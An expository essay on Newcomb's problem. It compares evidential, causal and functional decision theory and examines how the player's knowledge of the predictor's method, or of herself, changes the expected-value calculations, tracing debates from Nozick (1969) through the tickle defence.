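# Newcomb's problem and what the player knows about the predictor

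## Newcomb's problem and what its player may know

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Before the player chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing, or leaves that box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. The player knows these rules and that the predictor is usually right, but does not know what it forecast.

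The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. People have disagreed about the answer ever since. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Another 39% favoured taking two, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a tabulation on the discussion forum LessWrong. Among the 48 decision theorists in the survey, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

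The basic story leaves open how the predictor works and how much the player knows about it. Since 1969, people have claimed that if the player learns a little about the predictor's method, or about the part of herself that it reads, the right answer changes or the story turns out to be impossible.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists conditions that the puzzle needs but most tellings leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. After it fills the boxes, the player has ample time to think and may change her mind. She cares only about the money she gets in this one round. The predictor's accuracy, R, is the probability that it is right, and is the same for people who take one box and people who take two.

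Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, pointed out that the prediction could come before, during or after the choice, provided that nothing the player does can affect it. He also did not require anyone to hold a belief about the player, since a machine could run some potentially predictive process and pay out on the result.

### Two theories, two calculations

The possible winnings are these:

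| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected result, given that she performs it and given everything else she knows. Suppose R is 0.9. A player who takes one box has a 90% chance of finding the million, so her expected payoff is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. A player who takes both boxes gets the million only if the predictor was wrong, so her expected payoff is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Under EDT, she should therefore take one box.

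One-boxing would have the higher expected value even with a much worse predictor. If the predictor is right with probability R, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × R and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − R). The first sum is larger whenever R exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. The contents of the opaque box are already settled when the player chooses, so she uses the same probability p that it is full for both options. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever p is. R does not enter the comparison, so under CDT she should take both boxes however accurate the predictor is. Some causal theorists, including Howard Sobel, hold to this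 even when the predictor is certain to be right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

The best-known version on LessWrong is in Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), in which a superintelligence called Omega has been right on all 100 occasions so far and has flown away before the player decides. Yudkowsky's one-boxer taunts the two-boxer, "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" The two-boxer answers that Omega rewards irrational people and that it is too late to become one. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, had already given a more careful version of that answer. His two-boxer, Rachel, admits that she would rather have been the sort of person who refuses the $1,000. She envies such people the full box in front of them, but still thinks they are wrong to leave money behind. Yudkowsky replies that Omega cares only which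 choice people make, not how they reason, and that Rachel can refuse the $1,000 too.

Who ends up rich depends partly on how the predictor works. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, imagines a policy-maker who can teach one decision theory to a whole population. If the predictor relies on facts that the teaching doesn't change, such as age and sex, its forecasts stay the same, and a population taught CDT ends up $1,000 per person richer than one taught EDT. If the predictor detects traces of the theory, perhaps in eye movements or neural activity, people taught CDT will tend to find the opaque box empty. The two populations do equally well on average when teaching CDT instead of EDT raises the chance of a two-box forecast by 0.001. This settles what the policy-maker should teach, but not what one player should do with the boxes already in front of her,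 which is the question Rachel was answering.

### The gap

Accuracy is a handy number only while it is the same for both choices. The general rule needs two probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that the opaque box is full if the player takes one box, and *b* the chance that it is full if she takes two, each given everything she knows. Then:

- one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *a*
- two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *b* + $1,000

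EDT therefore recommends one box exactly when the gap, *a* − *b*, is greater than 0.001. At exactly 0.001, the two acts tie. Sjölander derives the general rule that the gap must exceed the small sum divided by the large one. If the opaque box could hold only ten times as much as the transparent one, the gap would have to exceed 0.1, and the accuracy 0.55.

With equal accuracy for both choices, *a* is R and *b* is 1 − R, so the gap is 2R − 1:

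| Accuracy R | Gap | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Lewis gave the same threshold in a different form in 1979. He averaged the player's confidence that the process would predict her correctly if she took the thousand and her confidence that it would do so if she declined it, and showed that the two conceptions of rationality conflict only when this average exceeds 0.5005. He used this low figure to argue that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each prisoner. In the dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A fellow prisoner is a poor replica of oneself, but the threshold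 is low enough for a poor replica to serve as the predictor.

The gap can be large or small whether the box is probably full or probably empty. A player who is nearly sure that the box is empty might give herself a 2% chance of the million if she takes one box and a 1% chance if she takes both. Her gap is 0.01, and EDT recommends one box because its expected payoff is $20,000, against $11,000 for both. Another player, nearly sure that the box is full, might put her chances at 99.05% if she takes one box and 99% if she takes both. Her gap is 0.0005, and EDT recommends both boxes, with an expected payoff of $991,000 against $990,500 for one.

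So a discovery about the predictor changes EDT's advice only if it removes almost the whole gap. If a player starts with a gap of 0.8 and learns something that cuts it to 0.01, her choice gives her far less evidence than before, but her expected payoff is still $9,000 higher from one-boxing than from two-boxing.

### Why the public record is not enough

The predictor's record describes other people, but the player needs probabilities for herself, and she usually knows things about herself that the record leaves out. Neal therefore uses two sets of probabilities, one for an outside observer who has only the record and one for the player. He accepts a scenario as a Newcomb problem only if the two agree, which means that nothing the player knows, from the city she lives in to the progress of her own deliberations, shifts her estimate of the predictor's accuracy for either choice. She can put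 R into the formulas only when this condition holds. Otherwise, the calculations that gave $900,000 and $101,000 do not apply to her.

A made-up population shows how much the two can differ. Of 1,000 players, 500 are philosophers, 495 of whom take both boxes. Of the other 500, 495 take one box. The predictor asks each player only whether she is a philosopher, then forecasts two boxes for philosophers and one for everybody else. It predicts 990 of the 1,000 choices correctly. Its accuracy is 99% among both one-boxers and two-boxers, so anyone who relies on its record will calculate a gap of 0.98.

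A philosopher who learns the method knows that her box is empty whatever she does, because the predictor leaves every philosopher's box empty. She gets nothing if she takes one box and $1,000 if she takes both. A player from the other group who learns the method can be just as sure that the million is there, and gets $1,000,000 from one box or $1,001,000 from both. Each has a gap of zero, so EDT now agrees with CDT that each should take both boxes. The predictor's record was genuine, but it came from mixing two groups, and within each group the choice had no connection with the forecast.

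This is called screening off. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but somebody who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer, so the pressure screens off the reading from the storm. With C for the cause, S for its sign and E for the effect, P(E | C and S) = P(E | C). In the example, C is the player's profession, S is her choice and E is the full box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the formula to the usual Newcomb story by taking the player's beliefs and desires as the common cause of choice and forecast. If she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether the box is full. The tickle defence of the 1980s is based on this idea.

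Neal finds the same structure in a game-show story written in favour of one-boxing, in which a contestant who takes both boxes is meant to look foolish. The predictor, Cassandra, is right 99% of the time. The contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra has asked her only whether she is one. Her classmates jeer when the contestant before her takes one box. She takes both, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000. She knew what Cassandra had asked, and could tell from the jeering that philosophy students tend to take both boxes, so she could work out before choosing that the opaque box was empty. If she was 99% confident of this, one box was worth $10,000 to her in expectation and both were worth $11,000, so EDT recommends taking both. Had she relied only on Cassandra's public record, she would have valued the one box at $990,000.

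Neal then repairs the story by making the student new to philosophy and having her classmates keep quiet. She still knows that Cassandra bases the prediction on her occupation, but she doesn't know whether philosophy students tend to take one box or two. If she considers herself typical, her own choice is now evidence about theirs. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that 99% of them take one box and that 99% take two. If she decides to take one, she should be 99% confident that the others do too, and hence that Cassandra filled the box. The gap is back at 0.98, although she knows both the method and her own category. Finally, Neal makes her a former military intelligence officer who doubts that she is typical of anyone in the department. Her choice is then weaker evidence about her classmates, and the gap shrinks again.

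### Method, self and forecast

The student's position changes with what she knows about three different things, which arguments about Newcomb's problem easily run together.

Knowledge of the method is whatever the player has learned about how the predictor works, for example that Cassandra bases her predictions on occupation or that another predictor scans brains. This knowledge alone may not change the gap. A player who learns that the forecast came from a brain scan, but not what her scan showed, still has only her choice as evidence of what was predicted.

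The player's self-knowledge covers her profession, her history and any inclination she notices while deliberating. This knowledge too can be useless by itself. Neal's examples include hating one's decision theory course, and it is hard to see how a player could use that fact if she knew neither what the predictor looks at nor how people who hated the course tend to choose.

A player who knows the forecast knows what is in the box, which closes the gap completely. Knowing the predictor's method and enough about herself can be enough to tell her the forecast, without looking in the box. Neal imagines players who choose at random, half taking one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart and forecasts the likelier act for each has an accuracy of 0.8. Yet a player who understands this and has settled on the 0.8 plan can be certain that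 the million is there.

Self-knowledge can also cause a problem for EDT, which compares what to expect given each act. A probability conditional on something the player considers impossible is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) therefore argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that an EDT agent who is already certain she will take two boxes cannot evaluate taking one. She takes two however good the predictor is, even though her certainty tells her nothing about the predictor's method.

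### When both boxes are transparent

In the extreme case of knowing the forecast, both boxes are transparent, so the player can see whether the second box holds the million before choosing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the rule that the predictor fills the second box if and only if it forecasts that the player would take only that box on seeing the million in it.

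EDT and CDT now both recommend taking both boxes. The player can see the money, so her choice is no longer evidence about it, and two boxes are worth $1,001,000 while one is worth $1,000,000. A good predictor foresees that an agent who follows either theory will take both, so such agents seldom see a full box.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), which gives the opposite advice. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, given that the predictor has worked out the same function. Two working calculators must give the same answer to the same sum, and on this view an accurate forecast must match the act it forecasts in the same way. The agent who sees the million therefore evaluates a policy for what to do when she sees a full box. At 99% accuracy, the policy of taking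 one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, where the second term covers the cases in which the predictor errs, leaves the box empty and she takes the visible thousand. The policy of taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only the million.

This looks absurd to many people, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that two-boxing is the more common view here. One of their arguments for FDT is that followers of EDT and CDT would both bind themselves in advance to take one box if they could. Another is that an EDT agent would pay to avoid information by wearing a blindfold. On the figures above, if the predictor can foresee the blindfold, the agent expects $990,000 with it and $11,000 without it, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to wear it.

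The theories disagree because they compare options from different standpoints. FDT compares policies as though the predictor had yet to act, whereas EDT and CDT compare acts for a player who already sees the million dollars and will certainly lose $1,000 by leaving the other box. The blindfold argument is a real embarrassment for EDT, as I think it would be for any theory that tells players to pay for ignorance, but a player who sees the money would still certainly lose the $1,000. FDT is also incomplete. It needs an account of what would be different if a given function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out how to construct one is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

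### What it means to change the problem

A claim that a fact about the predictor "changes the problem" may be about EDT's verdict. The test is then whether the gap falls below 0.001, the point at which EDT switches to two boxes. Everything in the game-show story concerns this kind of change. Neal denies that the original version is a proper Newcomb problem, and he is right in the sense that EDT and CDT no longer recommend different choices in it. But the original version is still possible, and a television company could film it.

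CDT recommends one-boxing only if the player believes that her choice may affect the contents of the box. Knowing the contents does not change its recommendation, since two-boxing is $1,000 better whether the box is full or empty. Suppose she gives probability *s* to an arrangement in which her choice determines whether the box is full, and otherwise believes she cannot influence the contents. One-boxing then gains her $1,000,000 × *s* and costs her $1,000, so CDT recommends it once *s* exceeds 0.001. This is the same threshold as EDT's, but here it applies to the probability of a causal connection. Neal argues that a predictor that simulates the player's thoughts would create such a connection, because the player could not tell whether she was the simulation, and the simulation's choice does cause the box to be filled.

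The remaining claim is that the scenario cannot exist because its conditions contradict one another. The plainest example uses transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor must forecast what the player will actually do, and she has resolved to take both boxes if she sees the million and only one if she does not. Either forecast would make itself false, as Neal notes, so no predictor could be right about her. The conditional rule avoids the contradiction because the predictor forecasts only what she would do if she saw a full box. She would take both, so the predictor leaves the box empty. She then takes only one, but the forecast remains correct because it was about what she would do if the box were full.

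A combination can also be impossible even when each of its parts is possible. If all thousand players in the earlier example learn the predictor's method and follow EDT, they all take both boxes. The predictor still goes by profession, so it is right about the 500 philosophers and wrong about the other 500. Its 99% record was possible, and so are players who know the method and follow EDT, but this predictor cannot keep that record with those players.

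## 1969 to 1977: the first questions about how the predictor works

In his 1969 paper, Nozick described a being that predicts people's choices. As far as the player knows, it has never been wrong about her own choices, and it has often been right about other people who faced the same two boxes, many of them similar to her. She is therefore almost certain that it has predicted her present choice correctly.

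Nozick then considered where such a record could come from. He thought that the player should take one box, and that there was no puzzle, if her choice could cause the earlier forecast or if the being could look ahead and watch her choose. So he stipulated that nothing influences the past. The being examines the player with complicated apparatus some time before she chooses, then uses a theory to forecast her choice from the state it finds her in. That state helps explain both the forecast and the choice, but the choice does not help explain the forecast. Under these conditions Nozick favoured taking both boxes, although he suspected that an adequate solution would go much deeper than his. He added that the being leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the player will choose at random.

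Nozick did not say what kind of state the apparatus reads, or whether the player could notice it in herself. Five years later, Gardner published Nozick's comments on readers' letters in the Scientific American column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. In them, Nozick still allowed that the being could be either God or a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains.

Nozick also mentioned a predictor that is right only 60% of the time, which is well above the 50.05% needed for EDT to recommend taking one box. Many of the magazine's readers had calculated that cut-off themselves and favoured one box because of it.

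### The scholar's gene

Nozick had considered a rule that would have proved those readers right. It allows an agent to rely on dominance only when the states of the world are probabilistically independent of her acts. Otherwise she has to calculate as EDT does. An act is dominant if it does better than the alternative in every possible state, as taking both boxes does whether the opaque box is full or empty. But the contents of that box are not independent of the player's choice, so the rule favours taking only the opaque box.

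He rejected the rule because of cases like this one, which he retold for Gardner's readers. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and any child of S will have the gene for it. T did not carry the gene. People who inherit the gene also inherit a tendency to behave like scholars. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic, however long he lives.

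To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose he values escaping the disease at 100 and the academic life at 1, and is 90% likely to have the gene if he chooses graduate school but 10% likely if he chooses baseball. Graduate school is then worth 0.1 × 100 + 1 = 11, and baseball is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. Under the rule, he gives up the career he wants because of what his choice indicates about who his father was. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice cannot change who the man's father was, only his estimate of it. Nozick concluded that probabilistic dependence is not enough to set dominance aside, because the act has to influence the state.

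He did not think this settled Newcomb's problem. He warned that nobody can settle a hard case just by producing a similar easy one, because whatever makes one hard and the other easy may also be a reason to decide them differently. He therefore asked one-boxers what difference between the predictor and the gene justifies ignoring dominance in one case but not in the other.

The example also has a weakness, which Nozick pointed out in a footnote to the 1969 paper. The man already knows that he prefers the academic life, and that preference should be as good a sign of the gene as his choice would be. Choosing baseball out of fear of the disease hardly shows that he lacks the scholarly tendency. Once he takes his preference into account, his choice adds little or no evidence about the gene, and EDT recommends graduate school too.

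To work as Nozick intended, the example needs a stranger sort of gene. The man must be unable to estimate from his preferences whether he has it, so that he can rely only on his parents' genes or his actual decision. Deciding against graduate school must also be good evidence that he lacks the gene, even when he does so because of the expected-value calculation. Nozick admitted that he did not see how to fill in the details coherently.

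The same difficulty applies to the predictor. If the apparatus reads something that the player can find in herself before she chooses, she may learn nothing more about the box from her choice. Nozick never specified what the apparatus reads, so his description leaves open whether she can find it in herself beforehand.

### What "usually right" leaves out

EDT needs a separate accuracy figure for each choice, but "right 60% of the time" gives only an overall one. The philosopher Isaac Levi made this objection in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Newcomb's many problems* (Levi, 1978). According to Neal, Levi took "highly accurate" to describe all the predictor's forecasts together. He argued that this leaves the solution indeterminate, since a predictor can be accurate overall without being accurate for each kind of player.

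If 950 of 1,000 players take both boxes, a predictor that forecasts "two" for everybody without examining anyone is right 95% of the time. A player who puts 0.95 into the usual formulas will value taking one box at $950,000 and taking both at $51,000. But the predictor is right about all of the two-boxers and none of the one-boxers, so every opaque box is empty. The gap between one-boxers' and two-boxers' chances of finding the million is therefore zero. Taking one box is worth nothing and taking both is worth $1,000, so EDT recommends taking both.

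In the earlier example, the predictor based its predictions on profession, and the philosophers had to learn this before they could see that their gap was zero. Here the player only has to ask for the predictor's record to be split by choice.

Of the first 148 letters about the problem that Scientific American received, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two, according to Gardner's column. If players split in the same proportion, a predictor that always predicted one box would be right 71% of the time. Every opaque box would be full, so each two-boxer would leave with $1,001,000.

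How often this could happen depends on how players divide. Let *q* be the share of players who take one box, *r₁* the predictor's accuracy about them, and *r₂* its accuracy about those who take both. Then:

- overall accuracy = *q* × *r₁* + (1 − *q*) × *r₂*
- gap = *r₁* + *r₂* − 1

When the gap is zero, the forecast is unrelated to the choice, and the predictor can be no more accurate than someone who always guesses the more common choice. It can then be 95% accurate only if at least 95% of players choose alike. Nozick found that people split almost evenly. With an exactly even split, 95% overall accuracy means a gap of 0.9, however the errors are divided between one-boxers and two-boxers. If players split as the letter-writers did, the gap would be at least 0.83.

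Even when most players make the same choice, a little predictive skill is enough to restore EDT's usual advice to take one box. Suppose 500 of 10,000 players take one box. The predictor forecasts one box for five of them and, wrongly, for five of the 9,500 who take both. It is still right exactly 95% of the time. But a one-boxer now has a 1% chance of the million and a two-boxer only about a 0.05% chance, so the expected payoff is $10,000 for taking one box and about $1,526 for taking both.

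Levi was right that the usual wording is incomplete, but one sentence is enough to complete it. Nozick had more or less supplied that sentence in another footnote, where he assumed that whether the predictor is correct is probabilistically independent of what the player does. This makes *r₁* and *r₂* equal. Later writers often state this explicitly. In Gallow's version, in *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, an evil genius is right about 60% of the time, whether or not her victims pay her.

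Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that no such repair can help. The player must believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take in her circumstances. Those circumstances include her having that very belief, so spelling out what she believes leads to an infinite regress. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that nobody can understand the problem, let alone solve it. They see a similar circle in the conditional probabilities, because a rational player gives one-boxing some chance only if she accepts those probabilities, and she can accept them only if she gives one-boxing some chance.

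This argument would also rule out ordinary predictions. A waiter can guess that a regular customer will order soup, and the customer can know that the waiter has guessed, without either of them getting lost in an infinite description. The predictor only has to forecast what this player will do on this occasion. The player can understand that without listing everything she will believe when she enters the room. If she is undecided when she walks in, she already gives both options some chance.

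### Mackie's list of predictors

Levi thought the story gives too little detail about the predictor. Others objected to the details it does give. Of the 148 letters, 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four more held that the predictor cannot exist because assuming that it does leads to a contradiction. George Fredericks, a physicist, objected that the predictor would have to know about every light signal due to reach the player's eyes, and so would have to collect information faster than light. That may be a fair objection to a perfect predictor, but it has little force against one that is right 60% of the time, since such a predictor could miss many of those signals.

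Other readers thought that predictable decisions could not be free, and so could not be real choices. Nozick replied that this argument is hard to make, because the being appears to be predicting choices.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie treated the question more systematically in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977). He calls the predictor the seer and cuts the prize to $10,000. The seer has been right about everyone who has played so far. Mackie considers the ways such a record might come about and what a player should do in each case. The last column below gives the part of the original story that each case seems to leave out.

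| How the seer succeeds | What the player should do | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| He always fills the box, then removes the money through a trapdoor if the player reaches for both | Take one box | The contents are not settled before the choice |
| The choice influences the past | Take one box | The choice can affect the contents |
| The same person plays many rounds, and the seer learns from each | Take one box | The choice affects later prizes |
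| He reads character perfectly, but players can shape their character beforehand | Become a one-boxer in good time | The decision that matters comes before the forecast |
| He reads character, but players can fool him | Look like a one-boxer, then take both | The seer is not reliable about such players |
| He hypnotises players into doing what he forecast | Take both, if only one could | The player is not free to choose |
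| He has a perfect psychological theory, and character fixes the choice | The question is idle | The player's reasoning cannot change what she does |
| He has been extremely lucky | Take both | The record is no guide to this forecast |
| He uses hypnosis or psychology that a few players can escape | Take both, for anyone who can | The seer has no hold on those players |

Mackie thought that if players can fool the seer, the best character to have is one that looks like a one-boxer's until the last minute. In a series of games, the player should seem each time to have reformed and to be sure to take only the closed box, then give in to temptation and take both again. Some of the people who wrote to the magazine had the same plan. They would try to settle on one box while the predictor might still be watching, hoping to change their minds afterwards. Nozick remarked that they underestimated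 the predictor.

Mackie concluded from his survey that "no conceivable kind of situation" meets the whole of the natural specification (quoted in Neal). He wrote that the paradoxical situation "simply cannot occur".

The survey does show that the player's choice depends heavily on the mechanism. Under both CDT and EDT, a player who knew there was a trapdoor would take one box, and a player who knew the seer had merely been lucky would take two. For a player with a definite belief about how the seer works, this analysis is far more useful than an accuracy figure alone.

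Mackie's conclusion that no situation fits is harder to accept, because it depends on a complete list of possibilities. According to Neal, José Luis Bermúdez was not convinced that Mackie had one, although he also doubts that real Newcomb problems exist. The list covers ordinary, fallible psychology least well. A seer might have a theory of character that is right about 60% of one-boxers and 60% of two-boxers. He makes his forecast in advance, hypnotises nobody, and lets players think for as long as they like. With Mackie's smaller prize, the gap has to exceed 0.1 for EDT to recommend one box, and here it is 0.2. One box is worth $6,000 and both are worth $5,000, so EDT recommends one box, while CDT still recommends two.

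The seer's 40% error rate already includes the few players who could fool him, so their existence is no answer. A player who knew that she was one of them would have a different gap, but most players do not know this about themselves, and many who believed it would be wrong. Neal reports that Mackie called the question of what to do idle when earlier character determines the choice, but softened this where character does not determine it rigidly. Mackie's argument is strongest against a seer who is right about practically everybody, but EDT and CDT can conflict without one.

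The blog post *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) defends Mackie's conclusion with a dilemma. A player who knows neither the forecast nor her own choice can expect them to match only if something links their causes. If the link holds regardless of how she deliberates, she has no decision to make, but if her deliberation can change the outcome, she cannot know in advance that the forecast will match.

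The second half of this requires more knowledge than the player needs. She needs to know how likely the forecast is to match her choice, not that it will match. A predictor can build its record on people who deliberated with the table of payoffs in front of them. If it predicted correctly for 60% of those who chose each option, that figure already includes the effects of deliberation.

### Two games or one?

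More than thirty years later, *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) gave the most mathematical version of the claim that Newcomb's problem is ill-defined. It argues that one-boxers and two-boxers are answering questions about different games. Gregory Benford, a physicist who had worked with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb himself would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

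They give the two sides names. Fearful takes one box and Realist takes both. Each has a different view of how the player's choice and the predictor's forecast fit together:

- Fearful: P(choice and forecast) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)
- Realist: P(choice and forecast) = P(forecast) × P(choice)

In Fearful's game, the predictor's skill fixes the chance of each forecast given each choice, and the player controls only the probability *q* that she takes one box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, her expected winnings are $900,000 × *q* + $101,000 × (1 − *q*). She does best by setting *q* to 1.

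In Realist's game, the forecast is independent of the choice. If the opaque box is full with probability *p* and the player takes only that box with probability *q*, her expected winnings are $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *q*). Whatever *p* is, she does best by always taking both boxes (*q* = 0).

Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate about each choice, and the player takes both boxes with probability 0.75. When the forecast is "two", the chance that she takes both is about 96%. When it is "one", the chance is only 25%. In Realist's game both figures would have to be 75%. The two games conflict in this way at any accuracy above one half, unless the player is certain to choose a particular option. Wolpert and Benford infer that the predictor's accuracy, on which much earlier work focused, is irrelevant to the paradox. *What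 does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2018), the longer version of the paper, calls the question "not properly posed" because its usual wording does not specify which game is being played.

The proof is correct, but Realist's game is not the one Nozick described. Neal objects that it removes the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. If the forecast is independent of the choice, the predictor is right about one-boxers with probability *p* and about two-boxers with probability 1 − *p*. These accuracies add up to 1, so the gap formula gives zero. Levi's predictor, which predicts two boxes for everybody, is the special case in which *p* is 0. In Realist's game EDT also recommends two boxes, so there is no disagreement to explain.

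Two-boxers don't have to believe that they are in that game either. Suppose a player accepts that the predictor is 90% accurate about each choice, and is currently as likely to take one box as two. Her probability that the box is full is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If she follows CDT, she uses that 0.5 for both options, valuing one box at $500,000 and two at $501,000. She also agrees that if she takes one box, the chance that it is full will turn out to have been 90%. All three probabilities belong to Fearful's structure and are consistent with one another. She differs from an evidential theorist over which of them to use when choosing. Neal cites Lewis, who insisted that the causal calculation uses unconditional probabilities, not probabilities conditional on the act.

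Wolpert and Benford say that they can resolve the paradox without mentioning causation, and they count this as a strength. They also say that their analysis is the same if the algorithm makes its "prediction" after the choice. The longer version adds that, in the extreme case, the algorithm could just observe what the player does. But if the algorithm fills the box after watching her choose, her choice determines the contents, and CDT recommends one box. If the forecast came first and was just as accurate, CDT recommends two. The joint probabilities of choice and forecast can be identical in the two cases, so a description that contains only those probabilities leaves out whether the box was filled before the choice, which the two-boxer's argument depends on.

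## The 1980s: what a player learns by looking inward

Nozick had noticed that the man with the scholarly father could learn as much about the gene from his own preferences as from his choice. In the early 1980s the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey turned this into a defence of EDT. Jeffrey had written *The Logic of Decision*, the standard statement of the evidential theory, but he and Eells both thought taking two boxes was right. They argued that an evidential reasoner who knows her own mind will also take both. Armendt's *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) describes their claim as being that decision theory can do without causal notions, which would make CDT superfluous.

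### The smoking lesion

A medical case illustrates the argument. A woman believes that smoking and lung cancer go together only because a gene separately causes both. Smoking itself is harmless in this example. She would slightly prefer to smoke, but she very much wants to avoid cancer. Smoking would be evidence that she has the gene, so EDT seems to recommend that she abstain.

Wolfgang Schwarz notes in the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that opinion on Newcomb's problem is divided, but almost everyone thinks abstaining is a mistake here. That made this case more awkward for EDT than Newcomb's problem. The post comments on a 2014 book by Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT and answers the objection as Eells and Jeffrey did.

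The answer begins with how the gene gets people to smoke. Presumably it gives them a craving, and people can usually tell whether they have one. Imagine 2,000 people, half of whom carry the gene. Of the carriers, 90% feel the craving, as do 10% of the others. Whatever their genes, 80% of the people who feel the craving smoke, as do 20% of those who don't.

| | Smokers | Carriers among them | Abstainers | Carriers among them |
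|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the craving | 800 | 720 (90%) | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| Don't feel it | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 1,000 | 260 (26%) |

Suppose that carriers always get cancer and nobody else does, that escaping cancer is worth 100 to her, and that smoking is worth 1. If she relies on the bottom row, smoking has an expected value of 26 + 1 = 27 and abstaining has 74. But if she notices the craving, she belongs in the top row, where 90% of people carry the gene whether they smoke or not, so the values are 11 for smoking and 10 for abstaining. If she notices that she has no craving, they are 91 and 90. EDT recommends smoking in both cases, because once she knows whether she has the craving, abstaining would not make her any less likely to carry the gene.

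She is still unsure whether she has the gene. The gap closed because the gene affects smoking only through the craving, and she knows for certain whether she feels it.

The same figures work for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor scans for a brain trait that usually makes people feel inclined to take one box, and fills that box for everyone who has the trait. A player who has not looked inward values taking one box at $740,000 and taking both at $261,000. Once she notices the inclination, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000, so EDT recommends taking both. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the imagined sensation that gives the player evidence of the trait before she acts.

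The tickle defence assumes that the cause works through something the player can feel, and that she feels it accurately. Bas van Fraassen questioned the first assumption by imagining a gene that also affects whether a person who intends to smoke actually does. Ahmed replied that such a person is choosing only whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this reply but is more worried about the second assumption.

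### Eells and the player's own reasons

Newcomb's story does not promise the player a sensation. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a tickle in the left little finger that occurs exactly when the million is in the box. That would settle the matter, but most players would wait for it in vain. Eells thought that a rational player always has something just as good, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. He called this a metatickle. His argument runs as follows:

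1. Something about the player is a common cause of the forecast and her choice.
2. Because she is rational, this cause can influence her choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make one option come out best.
3. She accepts this account of herself, and she knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. Once she knows them, her choice tells her nothing more about the common cause, and so nothing more about the forecast.
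5. The gap is therefore zero, and EDT recommends both boxes.

The defence depends mainly on its second step, which assumes more than it appears to. All players in the story have the same desire for money and much the same beliefs about the boxes, so those who take one box may differ from those who take two in the rule by which they turn beliefs and desires into a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich raised an objection of this kind. He argued that a player may know that her choice results from her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce it, and may doubt that she maximises expected utility at all. She could then still learn something about the forecast from her choice. Eells replied with a later version of the defence, in which the player also learns from the progress of her own deliberation.

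In Jeffrey's version, which does not mention a common cause, a player acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation. At the start, the thought of taking one box is good evidence about what is in the opaque box. By the end she knows what she has decided, and Jeffrey thought she then knows almost as much about the forecast as she will after acting.

### Ratifiable choices

Jeffrey also tried changing the rule. He called an option ratifiable if, supposing you have finally decided on it, carrying it out still looks at least as good as doing anything else. His motto, quoted in Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), was to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen".

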